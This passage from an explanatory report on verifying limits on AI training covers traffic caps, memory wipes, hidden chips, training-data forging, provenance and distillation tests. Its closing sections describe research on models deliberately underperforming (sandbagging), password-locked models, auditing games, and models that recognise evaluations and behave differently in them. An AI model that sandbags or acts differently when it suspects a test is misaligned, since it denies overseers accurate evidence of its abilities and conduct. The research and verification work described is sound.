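They also tested DiLoCo, a published training method that needs much less communication. The two machines trained separately and combined their changes only once every 500 steps, which reduced the total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The exchanges still came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which were easy to distinguish from inference. A fixed cap with no alarm would be less effective against DiLoCo, because at 1 megabyte per second, 100 gigabytes would take only about 28 hours to send, compared with almost four months for 10 terabytes.

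How low a cap can go depends on how much traffic inference needs, and estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an informal analysis based on about a week of research, starts from Google's average use, which was 480 trillion tokens a month when Google had the equivalent of roughly 3 million H100s. That is about 6,000 tokens per second for a rack of 100 chips, which needs only around 20 kilobytes per second. Lucid Computing instead plans for a rack at full capacity, reading up to 450,000 tokens per second, including many images, and then at least doubles the allowance.

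| Proposal | Cap | Time to send one 1.34-terabyte gradient |
|---|---|---|
| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* | 100 kilobytes per second per rack | 155 days |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 1 megabyte per second between machines | 16 days |
| Lucid Computing | 125 megabytes per second per rack | 3 hours |

Without a cap, a training step might take ten seconds, so even the loosest of these caps would severely slow ordinary training. The tighter caps restrict low-communication training methods more, but they could also interfere with image services or with racks that are busier than average.

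Lucid Computing makes up for its loose cap with two other restrictions. Each rack has only enough memory to run a model as large as today's largest, which the company estimates at about 6 trillion weights. Training a model ten times larger would take the memory of 36 to 71 racks. A router also sends each request to a rack at random, so one rack can't reliably pass its intermediate results to another specific rack.

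Lucid Computing estimates that training such a model under these conditions would take at least 350 times as many chip-hours as usual. An AI model generated the analysis behind that number, and nobody has yet built or attacked the system. The company acknowledges that the system offers weaker protection against models no larger than current ones. Developers would also face some inconvenience, because they would have to move web searches and code execution out of the racks.

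The traffic monitor also has to be trustworthy. Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran theirs as a program on the prover's own machines, and they call it trivial to fake. A serious version needs a separate device that the prover cannot alter. Amodo Design has built a prototype limiter that runs on separate network processors.

### Memory wipes

If a rack can receive only a little data, regularly erasing its memory prevents it from building up a secretly trained model. Each wipe deletes any training progress made since the last one. To keep that progress, someone would have to send it out over the limited link before the wipe and bring it back the same way. After each wipe, the operator reloads an approved model through a supervised channel.

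The cap and the wipes depend on each other. At 100 kilobytes per second, a rack can take in less than 9 gigabytes between daily wipes. At 125 megabytes per second, it can take in almost 11 terabytes, about as much as the full training state of a model with 671 billion weights.

Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* explains how to prove that a machine has erased its memory without trusting the machine. The verifier sends a short seed, and the machine uses it to calculate a long series of values, called labels, that fill the memory. It calculates each label n from earlier ones:

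L(n) = H(n ∘ L(p₁) ∘ … ∘ L(pₖ))

Here H is a hash function, ∘ means joining the values, and p₁ to pₖ are the earlier labels that n depends on. The verifier then asks for the labels at random locations and allows one millisecond for each answer. In that time, the main processor in Amodo Design's test could calculate about 40,900 hashes, but recomputing a missing label would take at least 65,536. A machine that answers in time must therefore have stored the label, which leaves no room at that location for anything else.

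The wipe has to cover the whole system at once, or the prover could move data from one disk to another ahead of it. A small part of the memory cannot be wiped, because the machine needs an operating system and drivers to carry out the procedure. Amodo Design thinks it can keep this part below one gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes).

It ran the full procedure on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, where it erased an attached drive and more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory. For AI hardware, it measured the speed of individual steps on a machine with H200 chips and scaled up the results. By this estimate, wiping the working memory of a tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes, and wiping the disks as well would bring the total to more than 24 hours.

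The disks are so slow because they cannot sustain their advertised speed. Amodo Design's one-terabyte drive was advertised as writing 4,000 megabytes per second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 gibibytes. Filling it took an hour and 35 minutes, and a GB200 system may have 15 terabytes to fill. Writing to several drives in parallel would help, and keeping the disks outside the racks might too.

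Without disks, a 43-minute wipe once a day would take up about 3% of the chips' time, and a wipe every eight hours would take up about 9%. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping every few minutes to stop the most determined cheats, which is far more often than Amodo Design's estimate allows.

### Compartmentalization

The proposals above restrict traffic and memory, while *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* also restricts the computation behind each output. A data centre's work is compartmentalized if it divides into separate pieces, each with a small input, a small output and limited computation. The paper argues that inference naturally has this property and that frontier training cannot have it. A developer would prove that its work is compartmentalized without revealing confidential information.

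One of the paper's authors gives rough numbers to illustrate the difference. The developer first commits to fixed weights and code. A verifier should then be able to reproduce any answer exactly from those weights and code, about 2 megabytes of input (enough for a million tokens) and a modest amount of computation. The result of training on a trillion tokens depends on about a million times as much data and computation, so it would exceed the limits on both input and computation.

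Dividing the training into small steps doesn't solve this, because each step needs the state left by the previous one. That state is not part of the original commitment, so it counts as input. For a very large model it would be 10 to 20 terabytes, which is 5 to 10 million times the 2-megabyte allowance. Compression could reduce the gap, but the state would have to shrink by that factor to fit.

If the argument is right, it would answer an objection to the other methods. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* finds no fundamental reason why training must always need more communication than inference, and predicts that enough research could find ways around bandwidth limits and memory wipes. The compartmentalization paper claims that its protocols would detect a frontier run even if the run used an algorithm designed to pass their checks. This claim is only theoretical so far,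 and it depends on reproducing outputs exactly, which somewhat slows computation on current hardware.

### When reinforcement learning looks like inference

In RL, most of the computation goes into generating and scoring attempts, which is inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test whether their limits would catch RL or LoRA fine-tuning, which also sends less data between machines.

This is a serious gap if the developer also has some hidden chips. The declared data centre could do the large part of the work that resembles ordinary service, leaving only the updates for the hidden ones. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that the current prototypes would hardly slow such training at all. It proposes three standards and expects that any one of them would be enough against current algorithms:

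- The verifier can account for more than 95% of the declared chips' computation or memory.
- The racks undergo a full memory wipe every few minutes.
- Re-running a sample of outputs leaves less than 0.01% of the traffic available for hidden messages. Current prototypes leave about 1%.

The first of these is a stricter version of the balance sheet. The verifier re-runs a sample of the declared requests, measures the resources they use, and scales up the result to check whether all the declared requests together would have kept the data centre busy. Memory may be easier to account for than FLOP. Generating text is usually limited by how fast a chip can read its memory, so its arithmetic units have spare capacity even when the chip is fully occupied with declared work.

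When the analysis appeared, no one had shown that any of the three standards could be met. Its author estimated that meeting one of them could delay training by at least a year, and later added that accounting for memory and re-running outputs seemed workable at short notice. The 95% standard is based on a guess that a state might hide about 5% of its chips. Cheating on less than that share of the declared chips would add little to what the hidden chips could already do.

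### Chips that nobody registered

The methods described so far require the verifier to know where the chips are. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of an agreement to fail as violations require less computing power.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and about 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns the chips does not always reveal where they are. In a separate effort that covered only large sites, Epoch AI identified data centres holding 15% of the total.

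Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts (enough for about 10,000 H100s), mostly by their cooling equipment. But 1,000 H100s would draw only about one megawatt and could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in about a month. A developer could also spread a run over several sites. Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers may arrange their hardware to avoid registration and monitoring, and says regulations need to be designed with this in mind.

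New chips are easier to control than existing ones. Only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, one company makes the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If that worked, a state would have to find hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

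For that first search, inspectors would have to rely on sales records, building permits, informants and whistleblowers as well as satellites. These sources also become less useful for smaller sites, which employ fewer people and leave fewer documents. Intelligence agencies have estimated hidden military assets with a median error of about 15%, according to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*. Its author expects them to do better with chips, but still doubts they would notice if China had diverted 5% of its computing power.

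## What the finished model reveals about how it was trained

Counting chips may not reveal a secret training run, but people may still be able to download the resulting model or use it online. Investigators can then examine the model's weights, or at least its answers, even without training records. They can often show that a developer built the model from an existing one, and sometimes that it was trained on a particular text. Showing that a model was not trained on something is much harder.

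### Why weights cannot show what the training left out

Someone who knows a model's weights before and after a training step still may not be able to tell which example the model was trained on. In the earlier training step, a model with the single weight 3 was trained on the input 2 with the right answer 4, and the step lowered the weight to 2. The input 1 with the right answer −1 would also have lowered the weight to 2. The model would have predicted 3, which is 4 too high, so the step would have lowered the weight by ¼ × 4 × 1 = 1.

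Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed that ordinary training has the same problem in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, a paper about removing the influence of someone's data from a model. They say that a dataset D′ forges D if a developer can take any record of training on D, replace the data in every step with data from D′, leave the checkpoints unchanged, and still pass a re-run with tolerance ε.

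Their proof relies on the fact that each training step averages over a batch of b examples. If the updates from single examples have a total variance of σ², the average has a variance of only σ²/b. Chebyshev's inequality then limits how often a batch's update lands far from the mean:

P(distance from the mean ≥ ε) ≤ σ²/(bε²)

With large enough batches, almost any batch could replace any other, because both are likely to land within ε of the mean and therefore within 2ε of each other. With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, both batches land within ε of the mean at least 81% of the time for batches of 1,000 examples and at least 98% for batches of 10,000.

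Thudi and colleagues also forged training steps for a small network that reads handwritten digits. They took steps that had used a certain image, tried random batches without it, and kept the batch that gave the closest result. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged weights differed from the real ones by about 10⁻⁶. They concluded that neither the final weights nor the full series of checkpoints can prove that a model never trained on an example. To verify such a claim, an auditor has to check the training process itself.

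The proof is limited by its assumption that both datasets come from the same source. It suggests that one news article can stand in for another, but not that cookbooks can stand in for virology papers. So a developer that trained on a whole forbidden subject would probably find it harder to forge a clean record.

Forging has also worked less well in practice than the theory suggests. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the differences between honest re-runs of four small networks, the largest with 5.7 million weights. They also tried the published forging methods on the same kinds of network. In 32-bit arithmetic, replacing a whole batch produced an error at least 10,000 times the largest difference between honest re-runs. In bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format, the error was still about 100 times the largest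 honest difference.

Replacing a single example was harder to detect. When one example in a batch of 100 was replaced, the error in bfloat16 was sometimes no larger than in an honest re-run and otherwise about ten times as large. But a forger has to replace the example every time it appears in the record, and early in training, when the model still predicts the example badly, there may be no good substitute. Nobody seems to have tested this on a model close to the size of a commercial one.

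A verifier can make forging harder by allowing less error. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves for linear regression and one-layer networks that the set of possible substitutes shrinks in proportion to the tolerance. If honest re-runs match exactly, the verifier can set the tolerance to zero. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding a valid substitute that matches exactly may be computationally infeasible even for simple models.

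The verifier can also take away the prover's choice of data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes selecting each batch with a random function whose output the verifier can check, and flagging examples that have almost the same effect as the data in question. Commitments made before training also help, because Thudi and colleagues' forger needs a finished record before looking for substitutes that fit its checkpoints.

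All of these defences need a training record. Without one, investigators can only look for positive signs that a model did train on something.

### Testing whether a model saw a particular text

Membership inference tests whether a model is unusually confident about a text. Models tend to predict their training data slightly better than other text, and the memorization test on checkpoints also relies on this. But some texts are easy to predict anyway, so the investigator has to estimate how well the model would have predicted the text without training on it.

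LiRA, one of the strongest methods for testing whether a text was in a model's training set, trains many reference models, some with the text and some without, and checks which group the suspect model resembles. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. It scored LiRA by its AUC, the probability that the method ranks a random text from the training set above a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

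The AUC stayed below 0.7 when models were trained on each text once, with about 20 tokens per weight. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for the largest model, although it did not fall steadily with size. Repetition made the texts easier to detect. For a model with 44 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the researchers trained it twice on half the data instead of once on all of it.

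An outsider usually can't run even this test, because it requires training many similar models on similar data. Methods that skip this training need less compute, but in controlled tests they often do little better than guessing.

A more basic problem is that nobody can say how often such a test would accuse an innocent developer. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that measuring this false-positive rate would require versions of the suspect model trained without the text. Outsiders can't produce those versions because they don't know the rest of the training data and can't afford to repeat the training.

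Some researchers instead compare the text with texts published after the developer stopped collecting data, which the model cannot have seen. But newer texts mention newer events, so the model may predict them less accurately for that reason alone. According to Hayes and colleagues, studies using such comparisons reported AUCs of around 0.8, and the difference in dates undermines those results.

Another idea is to test whether a model assigns a higher probability to a published work than to its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues show how this can fail by imagining that J.K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model that wasn't trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability in the text than "Leo Osborne", because it would have been trained on reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia articles about him. Combining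 results from thousands of documents would not fix this, since the same bias could affect all of them.

A developer that has kept its checkpoints and data can provide the missing comparison by re-running part of the training without the text, as researchers did with OLMo 2.

Getting a model to reproduce a text word for word is stronger evidence that it was trained on that text. Zhang and colleagues say the passage should be long, perhaps 50 tokens, and hard to predict, and that the prompt should not reveal it. The ability to summarise a book, which some authors cited when they sued OpenAI, is not enough, because ChatGPT could have learned to do that from Wikipedia. Verbatim reproduction can't be used to detect most texts, because they appear too rarely in the training data for a model to memorise them.

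### Planted strings

Investigators can calculate a valid false-positive rate if someone planted a random string in the text before publishing it. Suppose a news site adds the same random nine-digit number to all its articles. If a model never saw that number, it has no reason to prefer it to any of the other 999,999,999. Zhang and colleagues propose ranking the possible strings by how well the model predicts them. If X is the set of possible strings, the chance that the real one ranks among the top k by luck is

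false-positive rate ≤ k/|X|

The site can draw 999 other numbers at random, rather than test a billion, and rank all 1,000. If the real number comes third, the p-value is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If the site tests 20 different models, it should multiply the p-value by 20, which gives 6% and is no longer convincing. It could then compare the real number with 99,999 random ones. If the real number still came third, the p-value would be 0.003%, or 0.06% after the correction for 20 models.

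This calculation assumes that the site chose the number at random and that the number did not influence anything else in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding the string in a web page's code, where few people will read it. If another website copies the article with its code, a developer could get the string from that copy. The test would then prove that the model was trained on the string but not where the developer got it.

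In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024), Wei, Wang and Jia studied how to make planted strings easier to detect. They trained models on 100 million tokens and varied the length of the string and the number of documents that contained it. Using more documents strengthened the signal, with little further gain beyond about 200. Longer strings made the test more precise because the model's average loss on them varied less by chance.

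Planted strings became harder to detect as the dataset grew, but remained detectable if the model grew too. To test a much larger model, Wei and colleagues looked for hashes that already appeared in the training data of BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times.

The main drawback is that someone has to plant the strings before the developer collects the data. Ordinary data cleaning may also remove strings that look like rubbish. Wei and colleagues tested a less visible alternative that replaces some letters with near-identical characters from other alphabets, but the signals weakened when several publishers used the method. A negative result proves little, because the model may have seen the documents after cleaning had removed the string, or too few times to learn it.

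The same test could help enforce a ban on a particular dataset. Publishers of test questions already add canary strings to their files. If they choose the strings at random, they can test a finished model for them without seeing its training data. A positive result would also suggest that the model had seen the test questions, which could be an alternative explanation for a high score.

### Tracing a model to its parent

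Licences and agreements may forbid developers from building on a particular model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this that uses the order of the original model's training data. Developers normally shuffle this data, and models tend to memorise later text slightly better. How well an unrelated model recalls the same texts should not depend on their position in that random order.

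The original developer takes a random sample of passages from its training data and measures how well the suspect model predicts each one. It then calculates the rank correlation ρ between these results and the passages' positions in the original training run. To reduce noise, it can first subtract the results of a model known to be independent. With n passages, the test statistic is approximately

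t ≈ ρ√n

Even a tiny correlation becomes convincing with enough passages. If ρ is 0.01, then 10,000 passages give t = 1, and a value at least that high would occur by chance about 16% of the time. A million passages give t = 10, which has a chance probability of about 10⁻²³. The correlations in the study were typically between 0.001 and 0.1.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion weights. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. In three of the weakest cases, the fine-tuned models were much worse than their parents at predicting ordinary text. The method also detected a 7-billion-weight OLMo model after another 2.3 trillion tokens of pretraining, with a p-value below 10⁻⁴.

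The test also revealed a probable mistake in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a Pythia model that researchers often use to study training. According to the documentation, the model was trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates, but its behaviour matched the order of the data in the version with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

When investigators have only text that the suspect model wrote, they need either much more of it or more computing power. One method counts phrases in the text that also appear in the training data, and it needed several hundred thousand tokens to give consistent results. A few hundred tokens can be enough if the original developer repeats the last part of its model's training with the data reshuffled, then checks whether the original model predicts the text better than the retrained versions do. With 640 tokens from an OLMo 2 model with 7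 billion weights, the median p-value was 0.14%, but results varied widely because the test used only two retrained versions.

These tests can only confirm a parent model that is already suspected. They also require the order of the parent's training data, which most developers keep secret. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could reveal the order of part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that others could check the result.

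If the weights of both models are available, investigators can compare them directly, and Kuditipudi and colleagues cite recent tests that do this. One way to get a valid p-value relies on the units within a layer having no natural order. Two separate training runs start from different random weights, so unit 57 in one model should resemble unit 57 in the other no more than it resembles unit 900. An investigator can measure how well the units match in their actual order, then shuffle one model's units 999 times and measure again after each shuffle. If the actual order gives the best match, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

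A match would show that the two models share an ancestor, but not which came first or what either developer did afterwards. Many developers legally build on the same open models, so investigators would still have to find out whether this case broke the rules.

### Comparing a model before and after a stage of training

If the parent model's weights are also available, an investigator can subtract them from the suspect model's weights to see what later training changed. Some training methods leave a recognisable pattern. LoRA, for example, adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix, so the total change has a low rank, which means that far fewer numbers can describe it than the matrix contains. From this, the investigator can tell that the developer used LoRA, but not what data the developer used or whether the training was supervised or RL.

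RL may also leave a pattern in which weights change. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models before and after training with seven common algorithms. Only 5 to 30% of the weights changed noticeably. These changes were spread across almost all the weight matrices, and most of the matrix updates had nearly full rank, unlike those from LoRA. Runs with different seeds, data and even algorithms changed many of the same weights, far more than chance would predict.

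*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same range for RL, with 70 to 95% of weights unchanged, but only 5 to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. The difference may partly reflect the size of the updates. In bfloat16, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so a weight of 1 stays the same in the stored file if training raises it by less than about 0.4%. Supervised training with very small updates could therefore leave a similar share of weights unchanged.

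The pattern also may not distinguish between kinds of training that a rule treats differently. One of the seven algorithms, DPO, learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers, so it doesn't need a grader to score new attempts. Even if sparse changes proved that a developer had used RL, they would not show whether the grader had read the chain of thought.

To find out what a model learned from fine-tuning, investigators can run the same text through the model before and after fine-tuning and subtract one set of activations, the intermediate values the model computes, from the other. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow subject leaves clear traces in this difference. This could help investigators find a short, specialised training stage that a developer left out of its records. Training on a broad mixture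 of subjects might be harder to interpret, because many changes would overlap.

These studies compare versions of a model from before and after a known training stage. None of them takes an unfamiliar model and works out from its weights alone how its developer trained it. A company that releases only its final model may never publish the earlier version needed for the comparison.

### Evidence of distillation

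Distillation is harder to trace through weights, because the student can learn from the teacher's answers without copying its weights. A model calling itself Claude or ChatGPT is weak evidence of distillation, because many conversations with these assistants are online and the model could have learned the name from ordinary web pages. If a model gives its own developer's name, that is equally weak evidence against distillation, because developers routinely train their models to do so.

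Similar answers aren't reliable evidence that one model descends from another, either. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models with similar training data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant.

A watermark in the teacher's answers would provide better evidence. In the method Zhang and colleagues describe, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the teacher slightly favours the green ones. In one example they cite, a passage contained 28 green tokens where a human writer would have used about 9. The probability of this by chance was 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. A student can pick up the same preference, and tests can detect it even if only 5% of the student's training text had the watermark.

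As with planted strings, a positive result would show that the student had learned from watermarked text, but not how its developer got that text, since other users may have posted the teacher's answers online. A negative result is only weak evidence that the student didn't learn from watermarked text, because later fine-tuning can remove the watermark.

The company that runs the teacher model can also search its access logs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic says this violated its terms of service and regional restrictions.

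| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence linking the accounts to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, alternative answers to politically sensitive questions | Metadata that Anthropic traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool and computer use, vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
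| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

Anthropic says it is highly confident about who was responsible, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. Its statement describes the evidence but doesn't include the logs, so readers cannot check the attribution. Anthropic also competes with these developers and uses the allegations to argue for export controls on chips. An independent auditor with access to the logs could check whether the accounts belonged to the three companies.

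Even complete logs would show only what the account holders asked and what Claude answered, not whether they used the answers for training, for testing their own models, or for everyday work. Anthropic's best evidence of their purpose is the pattern of requests. Anthropic says DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which would be useful as training data. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

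The logs could also reveal uses of Claude that leave none of its text in the student's training data. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude as a grader for RL by having it score answers against a set of criteria. The student would then learn from its own attempts, so a watermark in Claude's writing would probably not reach it. To prove that the student was trained on these scores, an investigator would need to match Anthropic's logs with DeepSeek's training records.

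The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a student model gained. DeepSeek's total is less than 1% of the 16 million, but it is about 14 times the number of examples in the Shanghai project. Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of these developers depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic cannot establish this from its logs, because they contain no information about how good the Chinese models would have been without Claude's answers.

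## What behavioural tests can and cannot show about training

Anyone who can use a model can test its behaviour without seeing its weights or training records. Outsiders often have no other evidence, so people use test results to support claims about training. A low score on virology questions proves little about whether the developer kept virology papers out of the training data, though the developer might offer it as proof. A high score in mathematics is similarly weak evidence of distillation, though a rival might cite it as proof.

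### A score is a lower bound on ability

If a model solves 60 of 100 programming problems, it can solve at least about 60 of them, leaving aside lucky guesses and leaked answers. It might solve 80 with a clearer prompt, more attempts or better tools.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt must not supply the ability. For example, an examiner testing whether a model can translate French words may tell it to act as a professional translator, but may not include a French–English dictionary in the prompt.

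To show that a model lacks an ability, an inspector would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, including those nobody has thought of. Prompts can matter in unexpected ways. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

Even a real lack of ability is weak evidence about training. A model that lacks virology skills, for example, may have trained on virology papers and learned little from them, or its developer may have removed the ability afterwards.

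### The same score can have many causes

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer distilled its model from a forbidden teacher, and a 70% chance that it used permitted reinforcement learning. The model then scores above 80% on a mathematics test. If 90% of distilled models and 75% of the others would do as well, the probability of distillation is now

0.3 × 0.9 ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.75) ≈ 0.34

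The test raised the inspector's estimate only from 30% to 34%, because the result is just 1.2 times as likely under one explanation as under the other (0.9 ÷ 0.75). An even higher score would help only if distilled models were much more likely than other models to reach it.

Ten independent results of this strength would raise the probability to 73%, but ten mathematics tests are not independent, because they all measure roughly the same ability. Once the inspector knows that the model is good at mathematics, another mathematics test provides almost no further evidence about how it became good.

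### Why fine-tuning is a stronger test than prompting

Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's full ability. With prompting, the examiner can only search for an input that works. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights towards good answers, so the examiner doesn't have to find such an input. A handful of examples carries too little information to teach a complex skill, so if fine-tuning on them improves the score a great deal, the model probably had most of the skill already. This reasoning fails for long fine-tuning runs, which can teach something new.

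Greenblatt and colleagues tested the method on models in which they had hidden known abilities. They trained each "password-locked" model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the programming task, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights imitated the poor answers of a model with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password.

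On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries less information than a worked solution. Training on one kind of problem also improved performance on others, including some locked behind a different password. When the researchers had only weak demonstrations but could recognise a good answer, simple RL recovered most of the performance, as long as the demonstrations were not too weak.

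The results were worse when the demonstrations were poor or hard to imitate. Locked models trained on a weaker model's demonstrations performed better than that model, but did not reach their full ability. Fine-tuning may therefore be least reliable at revealing abilities that no available demonstrator has, which could include some that most worry regulators.

### An auditing game for deliberate underperformance

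An auditor can judge what a model can do by fine-tuning it and using the higher of its scores before and after. To accuse a developer of hiding an ability, an inspector also has to show that the developer deliberately caused the low score.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether auditors can detect sandbagging, the usual term for deliberate underperformance. A red team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a trigger, and three were benign. A blue team of three or four people had to tell them apart. It first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activations. It then had another 80 person-hours, when it could also fine-tune the models.

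| Model | What it really was | Blue team's estimate that it was sandbagging, before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on one computer security task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with odd phrasing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

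The blue team estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. An answer counted as correct if the estimate was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for a benign one. The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin would have averaged 2.5. The team wrongly accused all three benign models of sandbagging at first, and still accused two of them at the end. The scoring rules probably encouraged the team to exaggerate its confidence.

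Cedar made the sort of mistakes a weaker model makes, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. The team did suspect Yew, because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better.

Fine-tuning on one correct answer exposed Cedar as holding back. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's security task, but Oak's score there rose by about 35 percentage points in a later test. Oak had been hiding only 13 points, so the size of the gain is a poor measure of how much a model was holding back. Benign models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on a difficult science test, and most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe because they could repeat the demonstrated moves against an opponent that always played the same way.

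Training on other tasks did not reveal Oak's hidden ability, so auditors need to fine-tune on the task that concerns them. Taylor and colleagues recommend fine-tuning mainly to remove sandbagging, because the false positives make sandbagging hard to prove. They tested ten models, including those from a practice game, too few to estimate error rates. Hidden abilities may also be harder to reveal in models that reason about when to underperform than in models with a built-in trigger.

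Even a proven case would not show what the developer intended. Taylor and colleagues point out that a superficial attempt to remove a dangerous ability could accidentally hide it instead. Only the training records could show whether that had happened.

### Other signs that a model is holding back

Asking the model is easy but unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to ordinary models and several from AISI's games. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on three questions, and a smaller Llama model on six. Three other ordinary models answered all 11 correctly.

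Psychologists have another test for people who fake memory loss. Someone who guesses on questions with four options gets about 25% right. The chance of guessing ten or fewer correctly out of 100 is about 1 in 7,300, so a score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models instructed to underperform. The models favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), a Llama model with 8 billion weights chose the fifth or sixth option 58% of the time. An auditor could look for this pattern, but a more sophisticated model might produce a normal spread of answers, according to the paper.

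*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a way to measure whether a model is willing to underperform. Researchers give the model a harmless data-analysis task and tell it that one more correct answer will lead them to remove some of its abilities. A deliberate failure would show that the model might sandbag elsewhere, but not that it did so in any particular evaluation.

An auditor who has the weights can usually rely on fine-tuning instead, as *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges. Without the weights or a fine-tuning service, the auditor can use only the less reliable signs.

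### When a model recognises the test

Good behaviour in a test is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way in real use. Suppose there is a 10% chance that training gave a model a harmful tendency. A model without the tendency passes the test 99% of the time, while a model with it passes 20% of the time if it can't recognise a test. A pass then lowers the chance that the model has the tendency from 10% to about 2%. If a model with the tendency recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, it passes 92% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%.

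*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well models can recognise tests. It gave 12 models 413 records of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked them which were which. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. These figures depend on the choice of real conversations, because in a separate experiment the model that had written a conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings. They also show only what models can recognise when asked, and rely on the models answering honestly.

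Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, their reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5% of real ones.

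The models' guesses about the purpose of the test may explain the gap. When they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, which could be a reason to ignore a warning, they succeeded 22.8% of the time. The test and real cases were only approximately matched.

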